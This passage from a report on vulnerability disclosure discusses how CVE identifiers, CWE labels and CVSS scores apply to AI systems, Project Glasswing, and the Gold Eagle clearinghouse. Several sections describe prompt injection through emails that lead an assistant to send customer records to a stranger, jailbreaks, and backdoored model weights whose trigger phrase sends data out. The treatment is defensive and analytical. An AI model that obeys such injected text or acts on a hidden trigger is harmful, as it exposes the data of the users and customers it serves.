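4. Developers can act on the software around the model, by controlling access, limiting the detail in its outputs, watching for hostile requests and using safe file formats.

NVIDIA concludes that CVEs should be assigned to frameworks and applications. It compares an AI model to the database in an SQL injection attack, where the database works correctly and the fault is in the application that passed it an unsafe query.

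NVIDIA has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes models, and a CVE identifier on one of them would publicly count against its product. But it also makes software for running models, so its proposal would still assign some CVEs to NVIDIA's software.

The premise that a CVE needs a fixable weakness is too narrow, because the CVE rules tell CVE Numbering Authorities to assign identifiers even without a fix. NVIDIA also paraphrases only the first half of the CVE definition of a vulnerability and leaves out violations of security policy.

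An AI system can have a vulnerability even when its model works as intended. An insecure default setting also works as intended, yet CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should normally count it as a vulnerability. Similarly, a model that reveals a customer's bank details from its training data breaches confidentiality even though the calculation ran normally.

NVIDIA has a stronger argument when it says that these attacks affect models in general. A CVE record saying that a particular language model is susceptible to jailbreaks would be true of every other model too. Models differ in how often attacks succeed, but a CVE record expresses this poorly because it lists versions as affected or unaffected.

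The comparison with SQL injection is weaker because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which fixes the problem in databases. But the CVE rules partly support NVIDIA's position. Each product made vulnerable by using another product's functionality gets its own identifier if that functionality can be used securely. Developers can use a language model fairly securely by limiting its tools, so the identifiers for prompt injection should usually go to the applications that don't limit them.

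NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned training data that creates a reproducible backdoor in a particular set of weights. It accepts that such a model may deserve a CVE, but thinks supply-chain checks are often a better response.

### Why users of a compromised model need an identifier

Suppose researchers discover that a trigger phrase makes the email assistant's base model send data to an outside address. Thousands of companies may have downloaded that model, and many would have a fine-tuned or quantized copy under another name. Searching for the original file's hash wouldn't find those copies. If the researchers' warning had a shared identifier and a company's AI BOM recorded the base model, a scanner could automatically match the warning to the company's model.

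The supply-chain checks that NVIDIA prefers wouldn't warn users that a model they already run is compromised. Such a model also meets NVIDIA's criteria for an identifier, because it breaks a security guarantee, the fault is specific to one set of weights, and users can respond by replacing the model.

CVE records could cover the derived models too. Products that share vulnerable code already share one identifier, and a record can list a product as "unknown" if nobody has established whether the flaw affects it. That status would be useful because fine-tuning might weaken a trigger in one copy but not in another.

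Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* goes further, arguing that data poisoning and evasion (inputs designed to mislead a model) are new vulnerabilities that CVE doesn't cover, and that the existing information-sharing system needs to accommodate them. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it benefits when customers see more threats to defend against. The paper's case is much stronger for poisoned weights than for evasion, which affects nearly every model to some extent.

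A list separate from CVE could give malicious models identifiers, as OSV already does for malicious packages, whose identifiers begin with MAL. This would avoid broadening the definition of a vulnerability, but it would help only companies whose scanners checked the new list.

### The CVE AI Working Group

Specialists in AI and vulnerabilities formed the CVE AI Working Group in August 2024 to work out which problems in AI systems should get CVE identifiers, according to *No CVE, No Problem* by the security company Zafran. They soon found little agreement, and minutes from January 2025 describe the results of a survey as "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, 2025). The group began by clarifying basic terms such as model, system and parameters. By the end of April, it had a first draft of a playbook and a proposal to tag AI-related records, according to later minutes (CVE Program, 2025).

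According to Zafran, one of the group's early conclusions is that a prompt injection that only gets past a detector generally shouldn't receive a CVE, but one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functionality can. This distinction is useful because it depends on what the attacker achieves, not on how the attack is worded. An injected email that gets past an assistant's filter wouldn't qualify if the model ignored it, but it could if it caused customer records to be sent to a stranger.

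The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe the group's latest guidance, a draft playbook presented in October 2025 for organisations that release products containing AI. The playbook concentrates on prompt injection and on bugs in loading model files. The group's position is close to NVIDIA's, as it thinks most problems lie in applications and not in the models. At that meeting, the board was still discussing whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post, and members wanted it to distinguish more precisely between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits.

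The August 2026 rules contain no separate criteria for AI, so CNAs must still apply the general ones. Much of the programme's recent work on AI instead concerns the large number of flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. A forum in July 2026 covered this problem, and the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they discover.

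### AI-related records from 2021 to 2025

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. One agent proposed a category for each record, and another criticised the choice. The system then matched the attacks on AI itself to the types in NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
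|---|---|---|
| Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Flaws involving attacks on AI itself ("adversarial AI") | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

About two-thirds of the AI-related records therefore concerned traditional flaws, like the one in MONAI Label. Records of attacks on AI itself became more common from 2024, but few records covered some of the attack types in NIST's catalogue.

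The study covers only the flaws people record, so it doesn't show which attacks are common. If CNAs rarely assign identifiers to jailbreaks or poisoned models, those attacks will be scarce in the data however often they happen. Maugeri also worked from the public records, which are often short, and recommends that future studies add the full advisories and use more advanced models.

Classification errors could also change the counts substantially, because the categories are so small. If the system had mislabelled one in 1,000 of the roughly 126,000 unrelated records as an attack on AI, those errors would make up about a fifth of the 670. The small total is good evidence that CVE records contain few attacks on AI, but it is too imprecise for fine comparisons between types of attack.

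### Weakness types and severity scores for AI

CWE's entries for generative AI include CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", which applies when a product uses a model's output without checking it properly. Another, CWE-1427, applies when a product builds a model's input in such a way that the model cannot distinguish outside text from the developer's instructions.

The email assistant's program has the CWE-1427 weakness if it places a stranger's message directly after the employee's request. It also has the CWE-1426 weakness if it acts on the model's output without checking the recipient of an outgoing email against a list. The company can correct the second weakness much more reliably, because an ordinary program can compare an address with a list.

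Older entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration also apply to AI products. Robust Intelligence's *Leveraging Hardened Cybersecurity Frameworks for AI Security through the Common Weakness Enumeration* reports new AI-related examples in the entries for SQL injection, path traversal and code injection. For instance, if a model writes a database command and the program runs it without checking it, the existing SQL injection entry may adequately describe the fault.

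CWE-1427 is narrower than its title suggests. According to its guidance, a different label may be more suitable for jailbreaks and for injections that arrive through third-party sources the product shouldn't have trusted. The stranger's email is arguably such an injection, so the most familiar example of prompt injection may need another label. By mid-November 2026, only 29 CVE records cited CWE-1427. One of them, for a program called DeepSeek-Reasonix, also cited the more general weakness of mixing untrusted data with trusted data.

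Severity scores are even less suited to AI. The email assistant's score would depend heavily on its permissions. An injection might need no login but work only when an employee asks for a summary of new mail. CVSS 3.1 would score it 4.3 if it exposed only a little data and 6.5 if it exposed every customer's record, even though the model and the email are the same. A vendor scoring the product can't know which records each customer will connect to it.

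CVSS also does not record how often an attack works. Attack complexity can only be low or high, so an injection that succeeds once in 50 attempts may get the same score as one that succeeds nearly every time. Scores vary by CVSS version too. The DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw scores 5.3 under version 4.0, 6.3 under 3.1 and 7.5 under 2.0.

OWASP is developing the *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System* (AIVSS) because it believes that CVSS doesn't adequately capture attacks that use crafted inputs, and that a model's behaviour can change unnoticed after retraining or a change of prompt. These are real gaps, but a new score would help customers only if vendors measured the same attacks in the same way.

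Using AI to fill in the labels and scores may add errors. According to the CVE Program's (2026) notes from the July 2026 forum, one speaker warned that models often overstate severity when asked directly for a number, and do better when they assess each part of CVSS separately. Another speaker presented research showing that models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the exact CWE label for it.

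### Repairing a weakness that a model has learned

The third assumption behind secure development guidance is that a developer can fix a flaw in one specific place without affecting the rest of the system. This holds well for the software around a model. Windmill's developers added a check to one input, and DeepSeek-Reasonix's developers fixed a prompt-injection flaw by changing their program in version 2.53.0. In both cases, customers can tell from the version number whether they have the fix.

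A weakness learned in training can't be fixed by correcting a line of code, because the behaviour comes from many weights acting together. Retraining and filters can make attacks succeed less often, but in He and colleagues' tests some attacks still worked on retrained models, and both methods sometimes made the agent worse at its real tasks. The assumption that a developer can locate a flaw and fix it without affecting anything else therefore doesn't hold.

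Checking the repair is just as hard. A programmer can read Windmill's filename check and work out what it does with any filename, but a tester can only try examples on a model. Cattell, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) identify this as a basic difference from ordinary software, because a reported flaw in a model has to meet a statistical threshold to count as valid. A claim to have fixed a flaw has to meet one too.

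Suppose a vendor retrains the model and then tries 1,000 injections, and none succeed. The true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by a standard statistical estimate. At that rate, if attackers sent 10,000 similar emails to the vendor's customers, about 30 would work. This estimate assumes that the attackers' emails resemble the vendor's tests, but attackers have every reason to make them different.

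A hidden trigger is worse because a tester who doesn't know the phrase can't tell whether retraining has weakened the trigger. If researchers have published the phrase, the developer can test that phrase, but the model may have another trigger.

This makes the usual "fixed in version" entry in a CVE record misleading for a learned weakness. A more accurate record would name the test, the number of attempts and the success rate before and after retraining. CNAs may assign a new identifier when a fix is incomplete, so a provider that retrained its model every month could receive a new identifier each time someone reworded the same attack. CNAs can avoid this by following the rule that they should use a single identifier when they can't tell whether two problems need separate fixes.

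The safest remedy for weights with a known backdoor is to stop using them and switch to a model that has never had a known backdoor. A CVE record can include that advice even if the publisher never releases a fixed version.

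## Reporting and repairing flaws

Most researchers and software companies follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately so that the software's developers can fix it before it becomes public. The person who found the flaw and the developers agree on when to disclose it. A CVE record usually appears near the end of this process.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Suppose a researcher finds that the connector between the email assistant and the ticket system lets anyone on the internet read customers' tickets. A small firm sells this connector to hundreds of companies. The process would go roughly like this:

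1. The researcher privately sends the firm a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. This is much easier if the firm has published a disclosure policy, as recommended in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide written with American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners.
2. The firm validates the report. It reproduces the flaw, checks whether someone else has already reported it, and works out what an attacker could do with it.
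3. The two sides agree on an embargo, a period in which neither publishes anything. They may let in a few others, such as a cloud provider that runs the connector for many customers.
4. The firm's programmers write a fix and test it.
5. A CNA assigns a CVE identifier.
6. The firm releases the fix with a public advisory, and the researcher publishes at the same time. They often hold back the technical details for a few weeks while customers install the fix.

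An embargo has no legal force and depends on everyone's cooperation. Hackaday describes a 16-year-old flaw in EDK II, open-source code that nearly every maker of computer start-up software builds on. Researchers had planned to disclose the flaw in January 2027. AMI, one of those makers, posted its fix in a public code repository months early, and when the researchers noticed, EDK II's developers had little choice but to publish an advisory. Open-source projects often face this problem because anyone can read a fix as soon as a programmer posts it. With AI, an attacker may need only hours to turn the details of a fix into a working exploit.

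### Coordinators and deadlines

A coordinator is a third party that helps researchers and suppliers work together. It is most useful when a supplier doesn't answer or when one flaw affects many products. In the United States, CISA and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University do this work.

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains how the agency handles reported flaws. CISA compares each report with earlier ones, analyses the flaw with the supplier, and follows the work on a fix. Where necessary, it also tries to give users time to install the fix before anyone discloses the flaw publicly. If the supplier doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may disclose the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the supplier, even if there is no fix.

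Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but without a deadline a supplier could ignore the report indefinitely and leave its customers exposed. Customers who know about the flaw can at least switch the product off or restrict access to it.

Researchers may also worry that a government agency will keep their discovery for its own hackers. The US government has a separate procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for purposes such as spying. CISA says that reports sent to its disclosure programme don't go through that procedure.

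The software industry's usual deadline is 90 days. Anthropic, whose models now find flaws in large numbers, will shorten its own for reports it sends from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets these targets:

| Situation | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 30 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner |
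| Lower severity | 45 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner |
| Maintainer is making progress on a fix | Up to 14 more days, on request |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| Maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days | The usual deadline, but Anthropic brings in an outside coordinator |

Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details. It also promises to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

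The best argument for shorter deadlines is that other people with similar models may find the same flaw. This already happens. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that developers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. But the deadline appears to run from the date of the report, so it puts no pressure on Anthropic to report confirmed flaws. Anthropic could take months to report a flaw, and a volunteer would then have 30 days to fix it.

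### Reporting flaws in models

This process assumes that a flaw belongs to a product and that the product's supplier can fix it. Suppose the researcher instead finds a paragraph of text that makes the email assistant forward customer records, and the same paragraph works on several other companies' models. She would have to tell the developers of all these models and everyone who has built an application on them, and nobody has a list of those people. The flaw probably wouldn't stay secret for long once hundreds of companies knew about it, and they couldn't all fix it by the same date because each would have to retrain its model or change its application.

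Testing is also risky for the researcher. Many AI companies' terms of use forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so she could lose her account or face a legal claim for the testing behind her report. She can avoid this risk with an open-weight model by running it on her own computer, but she can use a hosted model only on the provider's terms.

The report has no agreed format either. A report about the connector would need only a version number and a list of steps. A report about a model also needs the exact prompt, the settings, the number of attempts and the share that succeeded, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If the provider has updated the model since the test, its staff may be unable to reproduce the result.

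*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy, makes three recommendations. Researchers should use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of conduct. AI companies should run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and promise not to punish people who test in good faith (a "safe harbour"). The industry needs shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

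Companies have made the most progress on the second recommendation, but they have only partly adopted it. In 2025 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many forbidden topics. Such bounty programmes pay for particular kinds of flaw and protect researchers who follow their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises prompt evaluation of good-faith reports, but requires researchers to obey all applicable laws and excludes residents of countries under US sanctions. Someone in an excluded country who found a serious flaw would have less reason to report it.

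Clearer rules might have prevented some of the dispute over whether Cathedral followed the terms of Anthropic's bounty programme. But no company can promise researchers unlimited protection, because an intruder could then claim that any break-in was research.

The other two recommendations have made less progress. There is still no common format, and the new government and industry clearinghouses were set up to handle software flaws. A broad reporting system for models would also receive thousands of reworded versions of the same jailbreak. Someone would have to sort them, and the people who sort reports for ordinary software already have too many.

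### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed the White House, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

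Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. One was wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The attacker could then have run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

Most of the open-source findings haven't got that far. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for its models' findings up to 2 November:

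| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after confirmation | 1,862 |
| Reported by Anthropic directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers, the programmers who look after open-source projects, had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Some of those reports were recent, and a patch counts toward the 12% even if few users have installed it.

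The first row counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities, before anyone has checked them. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated one another.

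Outsiders can't yet examine most of the findings, because publishing them would help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding in a ledger. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that nobody has rewritten the details, but not that the finding was correct.

Garrity reviewed the ledger in late summer and was unimpressed. It listed 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, while the dashboard at the time showed 421 patches. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities and so competes for the same customers' attention, but these comparisons use Anthropic's own data. The gap in severity matters most in practice, because an overworked maintainer who sees too many "critical" ratings will start to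 ignore them.

Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. On exploits, the research group combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. CVE records rated high or critical from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them.

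The test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports this doubt. Its developers had already scanned it with several AI tools, and only one of the five vulnerabilities Mythos Preview reported was confirmed, with low severity. Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true". Epoch AI's evidence doesn't settle whether he is right, but it suggests that the model's main advantages in this work are raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter, both of which save human time.

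### Strain on maintainers

On 30 July 2026 the CVE Program held an online forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said the number of vulnerability reports had increased tenfold or more. Many reports were duplicates or described bugs that posed no security risk. Obviously nonsensical reports were becoming rarer, but this didn't help much because a long, well-written report takes more time to disprove than a poorly written one.

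Stig Palmquist, who works with the maintainers of Perl packages, asked researchers for short reports with a demonstration of the flaw, a test and, if possible, a proposed patch. Some AI-written reports name files or functions that do not exist, and a team at the University of California, Irvine, is developing a tool called MINT that checks for this first.

Participants disagreed about how worried to be. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that talk of an "apocalypse" does harm, since the catalogue of flaws is growing partly because more organisations are finding and recording flaws that were always there. Attackers use only a small fraction of them. This is a good reason for companies not to panic over the totals, but it doesn't much help a volunteer maintainer, who has to read a report before knowing whether the flaw is one that attackers would use.

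Open-source maintainers also benefited less from AI than others did. In the forum's poll, researchers tended to be positive about automation, while maintainers reported little reduction in manual work. The organisers called the poll a trial run, and attendees probably had more trouble than average. The pattern is still unsurprising, because a researcher can generate a report in minutes and the maintainer may then spend an afternoon on it.

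### AI companies as numbering authorities

To address part of this problem, the CVE Program plans a pilot that would make leading AI companies CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) for the flaws they find in other people's software. It plans to run the pilot for six months and then decide whether to continue. Participating companies must have a person validate each finding, provide evidence that others can reproduce, and suggest a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer doesn't want suggestions.

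The AI company can't assign an identifier if the supplier is a CNA. If the supplier isn't one, the company must offer it the chance to get an identifier through a CNA of the supplier's choice. After 72 hours, the company may assign and publish an identifier itself if nobody else has.

Three days is very short for a volunteer who may be on holiday. The pilot's other rules reduce the danger by requiring the company to notify maintainers before public disclosure and to avoid exposing unfixed flaws. But the terms don't specify which rule takes priority if a maintainer doesn't respond. Counting the 72 hours from the day the flaw becomes public would be safer.

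Under one of the better rules, companies should not assign an identifier to a flaw that matters only in an unsupported or unrealistic set-up. AI models are good at finding odd cases that no real user would encounter. If AI companies followed this rule strictly, customers would avoid a lot of pointless patching.

### Gold Eagle

The US government has set up its own clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, for flaws found with AI. The White House (2026) launched it in mid-July under a June executive order. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, it is housed in the Treasury, with support from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which partly explains the Treasury's role.

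Gold Eagle receives reports of software vulnerabilities, particularly in open-source code and in systems that run critical infrastructure. Officials want it to stop different groups from scanning the same software, check that reported flaws are real, decide which are urgent, and get patches to the people who need them. A team of engineers from government and industry works on the fixes.

Gold Eagle is connected to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), CISA's main system for coordinated disclosure. CISA explained on 14 August that Gold Eagle takes in large numbers of AI-generated reports, removes duplicates and does the first checks (ExecutiveGov, 2026). A report that meets CISA's requirements then opens a case in VINCE, where the usual work with the supplier begins. At the launch, officials had described VINCE as the front door to Gold Eagle, which may explain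 why outsiders found the arrangement confusing.

A researcher with one ordinary flaw to report should still submit it directly to VINCE, according to CISA guidance quoted in the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). A company under attack should use the normal incident channels. A notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* announced that VINCE's successor, VINCE-NT, would arrive on 17 September and that all reports meant for CISA should go through it after 17 November.

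Officials declined to name the companies taking part in the clearinghouse and mentioned only "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies", according to CNN's Gold in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anthropic has said it would participate. Industry had already started similar projects, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, which Anthropic and Microsoft support, and Athena, from the security company Chainguard and partners such as Cisco and JPMorgan Chase.

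A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked security specialists what they thought. Their criticisms fell into several groups:

| Criticism | Who made it | Government's position |
|---|---|---|
| The private sector and CISA could do this work without a new body | Alex Stamos, then at the security company Corridor | Gold Eagle supplements existing efforts and doesn't replace them |
| CERT/CC has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months | Katie Moussouris of Luta Security | VINCE will use automation and AI to sort reports, according to Carnegie Mellon |
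| The Treasury lacks experience and researchers' trust | Moussouris | CISA helps to run the system |
| A central store of unpatched flaws will attract hackers | Moussouris | Officials said in July that they were building a way to share flaws without leaks |
| Most people will still report to the software's developers first | Dan Lorenc of Chainguard | CISA presents Gold Eagle as an additional channel |

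The replies are weakest on staffing, because neither CISA nor Carnegie Mellon promised more people to persuade reluctant suppliers to fix flaws. Software can remove duplicate reports, but it can't do that work. On 28 October Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's vulnerability work, said Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. If its AI discarded 99% of 300,000 reports, analysts would still have 3,000 to handle.

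Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that hackers got into some systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in November, which makes the worry about a central target look more serious. Those systems hold financial records and aren't part of Gold Eagle, but a list of unpatched flaws in widely used software would be far more valuable to an attacker than most records the Treasury keeps. The best protection is to delete each report once its patch is out and to give participants only the reports they can act on.

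Companies may also hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, former government security official Shane Barney calls for clearer legal protection for those who report flaws. Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 information-sharing law for this protection, and the administration warned at the launch that the project would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the law expire.

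Moussouris thought that a clearinghouse that checked reports before they reached maintainers would be valuable if the government ran it well. Lorenc doubted that checking was still the main problem, since companies had become better at filtering their models' findings, but wanted the government to tell people about flaws and what to do about them. The government knows more than any company about which flaws foreign spies and criminals want. Moussouris also advised officials to record the current state of patching so that they can later tell whether Gold Eagle has improved it.

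### Is repair now the bottleneck?

Anthropic argues that progress in software security used to be limited by how quickly people could find flaws, and is now limited by how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Discovery no longer seems to be the limit, at least for code that nobody has scanned thoroughly. But different people handle different parts of a repair, and writing the fix is only one source of delay.

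In the Glasswing figures, the first large drop comes before candidates reach maintainers. Outside firms had not reviewed about 31,600 candidates. Another 4,100 or so had been confirmed but not sent to maintainers through the firms, although some were already known. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Participants in the CVE forum likewise named triage (deciding which reports are real and urgent) as the main bottleneck, and said repair was also falling behind.

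Writing a patch can be quick once someone starts. High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's May report, but that average excludes the many flaws not yet patched. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with one of its tools, while maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source projects. Chris Nims of Capital One told the CVE forum that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed them. A company has paid staff, knows its own code and doesn't need an embargo. Paying maintainers, or lending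 them engineers, would therefore probably help more than scanning their projects again.

The last delay is in customers installing the patch. GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026) cites Verizon's annual data breach report, which found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 days, and had completely fixed only 26% of these flaws. Anthropic's 30-day wait before it publishes technical details would end before many customers had installed the patch.

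Installing patches faster would solve only part of the problem. In March the security company Mandiant said that patches came out an average of seven days after the exploits, so for many flaws customers had nothing to install when the attacks began. Until a patch comes out, customers need other defences, such as taking the affected system off the internet. Companies that rush to install patches also risk outages like those of autumn 2026.

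The number of unpatched flaws also overstates the danger. Gazlay said in October that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", and advised agencies to start with systems that face the internet and flaws that attackers are known to use. The company with the email assistant would first repair a flaw in the ticket connector if outsiders can reach it. It could leave a similar flaw in an internal reporting tool with three users until the next routine update.

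### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

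They didn't name the affected algorithms. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that they have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and timelines. Britain's NCSC, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and involved algorithms in use.

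Coordinated disclosure doesn't work well for a weakness in the mathematics behind cryptography, because no supplier owns the mathematics and thousands of products may depend on it. An embargo until everyone had a fix could last for years, because organisations have to find and replace the old cryptography in every system they run. Attackers may also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they learn of the weakness, so each month of delay may expose more data.

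However, the post-quantum standards already provide a fix. The companies could tell everyone to move to them without explaining what was wrong with the old methods. With ordinary software this rarely works, since an urgent update shows attackers which product to examine. According to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up their move on 2 December, and eight large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the government's advice that day.

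Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which explained attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other cryptographers could study the work without putting anyone at risk. The case for withholding the method is much stronger for the December findings because they concern cryptography that people rely on.

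Telling the US government first is harder to judge. The government can warn the operators of power grids and banks, and its own experts can check the finding. But the NSA also breaks other countries' codes, and a secret weakness in widely used cryptography would be extremely useful for that. The companies say only that they told "the US government", so the rule that keeps reports to CISA's disclosure programme out of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process may not apply. Other countries have to trust American agencies to share what they know in time, and most of those countries have had no public assurance of this.

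The people who can reduce the danger should hear about the result first, including some outside government. They include the maintainers of the main cryptographic libraries, the standards bodies, and a few independent cryptographers who could confirm the result under an embargo. The public warning should follow within weeks, since most organisations need a long time to change their systems and don't need the details to start. The full method can be withheld until critical systems have moved, but not indefinitely, because other researchers need to see it to learn from it.

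The companies gave no date for publishing the details. They could set one now and publish a hash of the findings, as Anthropic does in its ledger, so that outsiders could later check what the companies knew in December. A fixed date might arrive before hospitals and small governments had finished the move, but even a date that the companies could postpone, with a public explanation each time, would be better than none.

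OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to the new post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, and the most critical ones sooner. The company with the email assistant can begin by listing where it uses encryption and digital signatures, including the signature check on its model files, and asking each supplier when it will support the standards. It doesn't need to know which algorithms are weak to take these steps.

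## Sharing threat information between companies and governments

Coordinated disclosure gets news of a flaw in a product to the people who can fix it. Companies that use the product also need to know what attackers are doing, because an attacker may reach dozens of them before a fix exists, and some attacks don't depend on a fixable flaw.

### Threat information and other kinds of report

Threat information describes attackers' activity in enough detail to help others defend themselves. Some of it is indicators, or signs of a particular attack, such as the sender of a hostile email, the hash of a malicious file or the web address that receives stolen data. A company can add these to its filters within minutes. Descriptions of attackers' methods are more general and take more work to use. Accounts of whole incidents also explain how the victim noticed the attack and which countermeasures worked.

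Suppose an email tricks the company's assistant into sending customer records to a stranger, and the trick works because the connector never checks the recipient of an outgoing message. A vulnerability report to the connector's developers would describe the missing check and needn't mention the attacker. Threat information would go to other companies with similar assistants and describe the sender, the trick and the receiving address. A public incident report would tell customers what happened to their data, perhaps weeks later, and probably leave out most of the technical detail.

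Indicators go out of date quickly when the attack is a piece of text. An attacker can reword an injected instruction in seconds, and a filter that looks for the original wording will miss the new version. The underlying technique lasts longer, so companies would probably gain more from a description of it than from a copy of one email that used it. Sharing the exact text is also risky, because anyone who receives it can try it on other assistants.

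### Why companies hold back

A company that shares a report of an attack may create evidence against itself. If a customer sues, the report could show that the company knew about a weakness and did not fix it. Any logs it shares may also contain personal data that the company has no right to disclose.

Competition law is a particular worry for AI developers because the companies with the most useful information are direct rivals. If three of them share information about suspicious customers and then all close the same accounts, they may be stopping an attacker, but an outsider could see this as an agreement to refuse someone service.

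Many companies also fear that sharing threat information will harm their reputation. Much sharing takes place through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), membership bodies that usually serve a single industry. In a panel discussion reported by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Denise Anderson, who heads the health care ISAC, recalled that in the early days of the financial ISAC, banks were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, which discouraged others. Members shared more once the ISAC had made sharing easier and they could see who was contributing.

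The company that shares also does the work, while others get most of the benefit. An engineer might spend two days writing up an attack that the company has already stopped. If 200 other companies then avoid the same attack, the engineer's company gains nothing directly, and it will share again only if it expects useful warnings in return. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality centre told the same panel that members would lose trust in their centres if automation filled the exchange with noise.

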